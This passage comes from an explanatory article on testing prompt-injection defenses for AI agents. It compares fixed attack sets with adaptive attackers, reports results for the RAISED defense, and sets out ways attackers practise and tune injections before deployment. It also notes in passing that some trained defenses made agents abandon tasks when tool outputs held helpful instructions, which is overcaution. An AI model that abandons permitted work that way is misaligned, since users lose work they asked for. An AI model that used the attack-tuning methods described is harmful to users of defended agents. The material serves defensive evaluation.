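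Fixed tests are also better for finding out why a defense works. If an adaptive attacker writes new texts for each version of the defense, a difference in scores may come from the defense or from the attacker's luck. If the texts stay the same, only the defense has changed. Fixed tests catch regressions for the same reason. If last month's attacks fail on the old model and work on the new one, something in the update made the model less safe.

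A model that follows an old, widely known injection is insecure, so developers don't need an adaptive attack to confirm a bad result, and they can fix the problem before paying for experts. They can also make a fixed test harder. Attacks that beat robust models tend to work on weaker ones, so a list of attacks that beat the most robust model available would be more demanding than AgentDojo's template.

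Finally, a fixed test may closely resemble what many attackers do. Someone who hides the same text in a million emails doesn't see most of the replies and can't revise the text for each recipient. Shi and colleagues considered this the most worrying kind of attack, because one text that takes little effort to write can reach many users at once.

### A defense that claims only what it tested

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, published in October, show what a careful defense paper based on fixed tests looks like. Their method trains a model to act as though an injection were not there. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, solves them, and writes injections to hide in the tool outputs. A second copy then learns to give each next token the same probability as the frozen copy did on the clean text, even when the injection is present. It minimizes

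average over tokens of KL( q(token | clean text) ‖ p(token | clean or injected text) )

where q comes from the frozen copy, p comes from the copy in training, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Many of the invented tasks require the agent to follow a helpful instruction in a tool output, because other trained defenses had taught models to stop at such steps and leave the task unfinished.

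The table compares RAISED with Spotlighting and SecAlign++ (the training method behind MetaSecAlign), two defenses that Nasr and colleagues had broken. All attacks came from the benchmarks' stored sets.

| Model and defense | Clean utility, AgentDojo | ASR, AgentDojo | Clean utility, *AgentDyn* | ASR, *AgentDyn* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, none | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
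| Gemma-4-12B, RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, none | 88.7% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Spotlighting | 89.7% | 0.9% | 73.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED | 87.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

On Gemma, the fixed test gives good evidence that RAISED keeps the agent more useful than SecAlign++ does. Dhouib and colleagues also trained Gemma on identical data with three objectives. All three resulting models had attack rates of about 2% on *AgentDyn*, but clean utility was 17.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 48.6% with SecAlign++'s objective and 55.5% with their own. An adaptive attacker would have made this comparison harder to interpret.

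Fixed tests of ordinary ability also revealed a regression that the attack rate alone would not have shown. Doubling the length of SecAlign++ training on a third model, Nemotron, cut the AgentDojo attack rate from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of Python programming problems fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

The attack rates are much weaker evidence about security. SecAlign++ and Spotlighting score about as well here as the new method, RAISED, but the search attack by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat a model trained with SecAlign++ and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting. Those tests used different models, and RAISED may resist such attacks better, but an attack rate near 1% on these stored attacks does not show whether a defense can resist an adaptive attacker.

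Dhouib and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, using the public code for *PISmith*, which trains an attacker model by rewarding its successes. For most combinations of model and defense, every attempt failed and the reward stayed at zero. The attacker learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers did not report these runs as a robustness result, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." They limited their claim to injections chosen without reference to the defended model and said that robustness to adaptive attacks remained an open question.

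Many earlier defense papers would have presented the same zeros as a success, but the test could have gone further. The Gemini team had the same trouble with attacks that either succeed or fail, so for TAP they scored near misses by how closely the model's output matched the desired tool call. Nasr and colleagues had a second model rate each failure. Dhouib and colleagues considered changes to *PISmith* outside the scope of their work. They could also have tuned attack texts on the undefended Gemma, where attacks often succeed, and then tried them on the defended version. In Google's tests, this approach sometimes worked better than adapting attacks directly to the defended model.

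### Attackers who practice first

The argument from mass emails is flawed because an attacker who can't revise a text after sending it may still have revised it beforehand. A criminal can rent the same model, try hundreds of versions on a private account, and send only the best one. Such an attack is adaptive even though every victim receives the same text. Google's tests follow this pattern, using thousands of practice queries and then the same text in every conversation. CAISI's attacks also worked in settings their writers had not used. Some attackers could even learn from live targets, since *AutoDojo* needed only a count of successes.

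Attackers have more to gain from practicing against a published defense. If many companies install the same filter, one text that gets past it works on all of their customers. Once one person finds that text, everyone else can copy it, so even unskilled attackers may soon use attacks that are missing from the stored list.

A company can hinder outside attackers with private filters, and it may notice an account that sends thousands of suspicious queries. Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed no rate limits or monitoring, and they tested the model without the other protections in Google's products. A real attacker would therefore often do worse than their figures suggest, though probably better than a stored list of attacks.

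How much this matters depends on the share of attackers who practice, which none of these tests measures. Suppose a defense lets through 1% of stored attacks and 90% of adapted ones, and 5% of attackers adapt. Overall success is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% = 5.45%

The fixed test gives a 1% success rate, but the actual rate is more than five times higher, and the few attackers who adapt account for 83% of the successes. As a defense gets better at stopping stored attacks, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from adaptive attackers, whom the fixed test leaves out.

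### Problems that are hard to define

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that better testing habits might not be enough. Research on image classifiers made slow progress over a decade even though it had clear rules, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 to cause a wrong label. They argued that three things have become harder with language models.

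The first difficulty is defining the problem. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. The second is solving it. Automatic searches over text are weak, so a defender can't run a strong standard attack during training the way Mądry and colleagues did with PGD. The third is evaluation. A defense that blocks bad answers using the same model as the test's judge would get a perfect score, because it would remove the answers the judge would mark as harmful. Companies also change closed models without announcing it, so even a fixed test may give a different result next month for reasons nobody outside the company can identify.

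Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers believe the work has become messier because it now deals with real threats instead of toy problems, and believe that defenses that usually work may be enough. The paper's objections apply more to jailbreaks than to agents, because a program can check an agent's actions without deciding what counts as harmful. Agents remain hard to test mainly because nobody can list every text an attacker might plant.

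They recommend that researchers state whether they are demonstrating a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding. One convincing attack can be valuable as a demonstration, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For advancing scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow problems with formal rules. Fixed conditions are appropriate for that work, as long as nobody mistakes success on the narrow problem for security in general.

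### Matching the claim to the test

A developer can make a defensible claim from any of these tests by including its limits.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Stored attacks, run on every version | The new version resists these texts at least as well as the old one |
| Stored attacks that beat a more robust model | The model also resists attacks known to work on a stronger one |
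| Stored attacks on changed pages or tasks | The result does not depend on one layout or one set of tasks |
| Adaptive search with a stated budget and access | This search did not find a way in within that budget |
| Bug bounty or contest | These people did not find a way in with the time and rewards on offer |
| Ordinary tasks without an attack | The defense leaves the agent useful for tasks like these |
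| Adaptive search that also fails without the defense | None about the defense |
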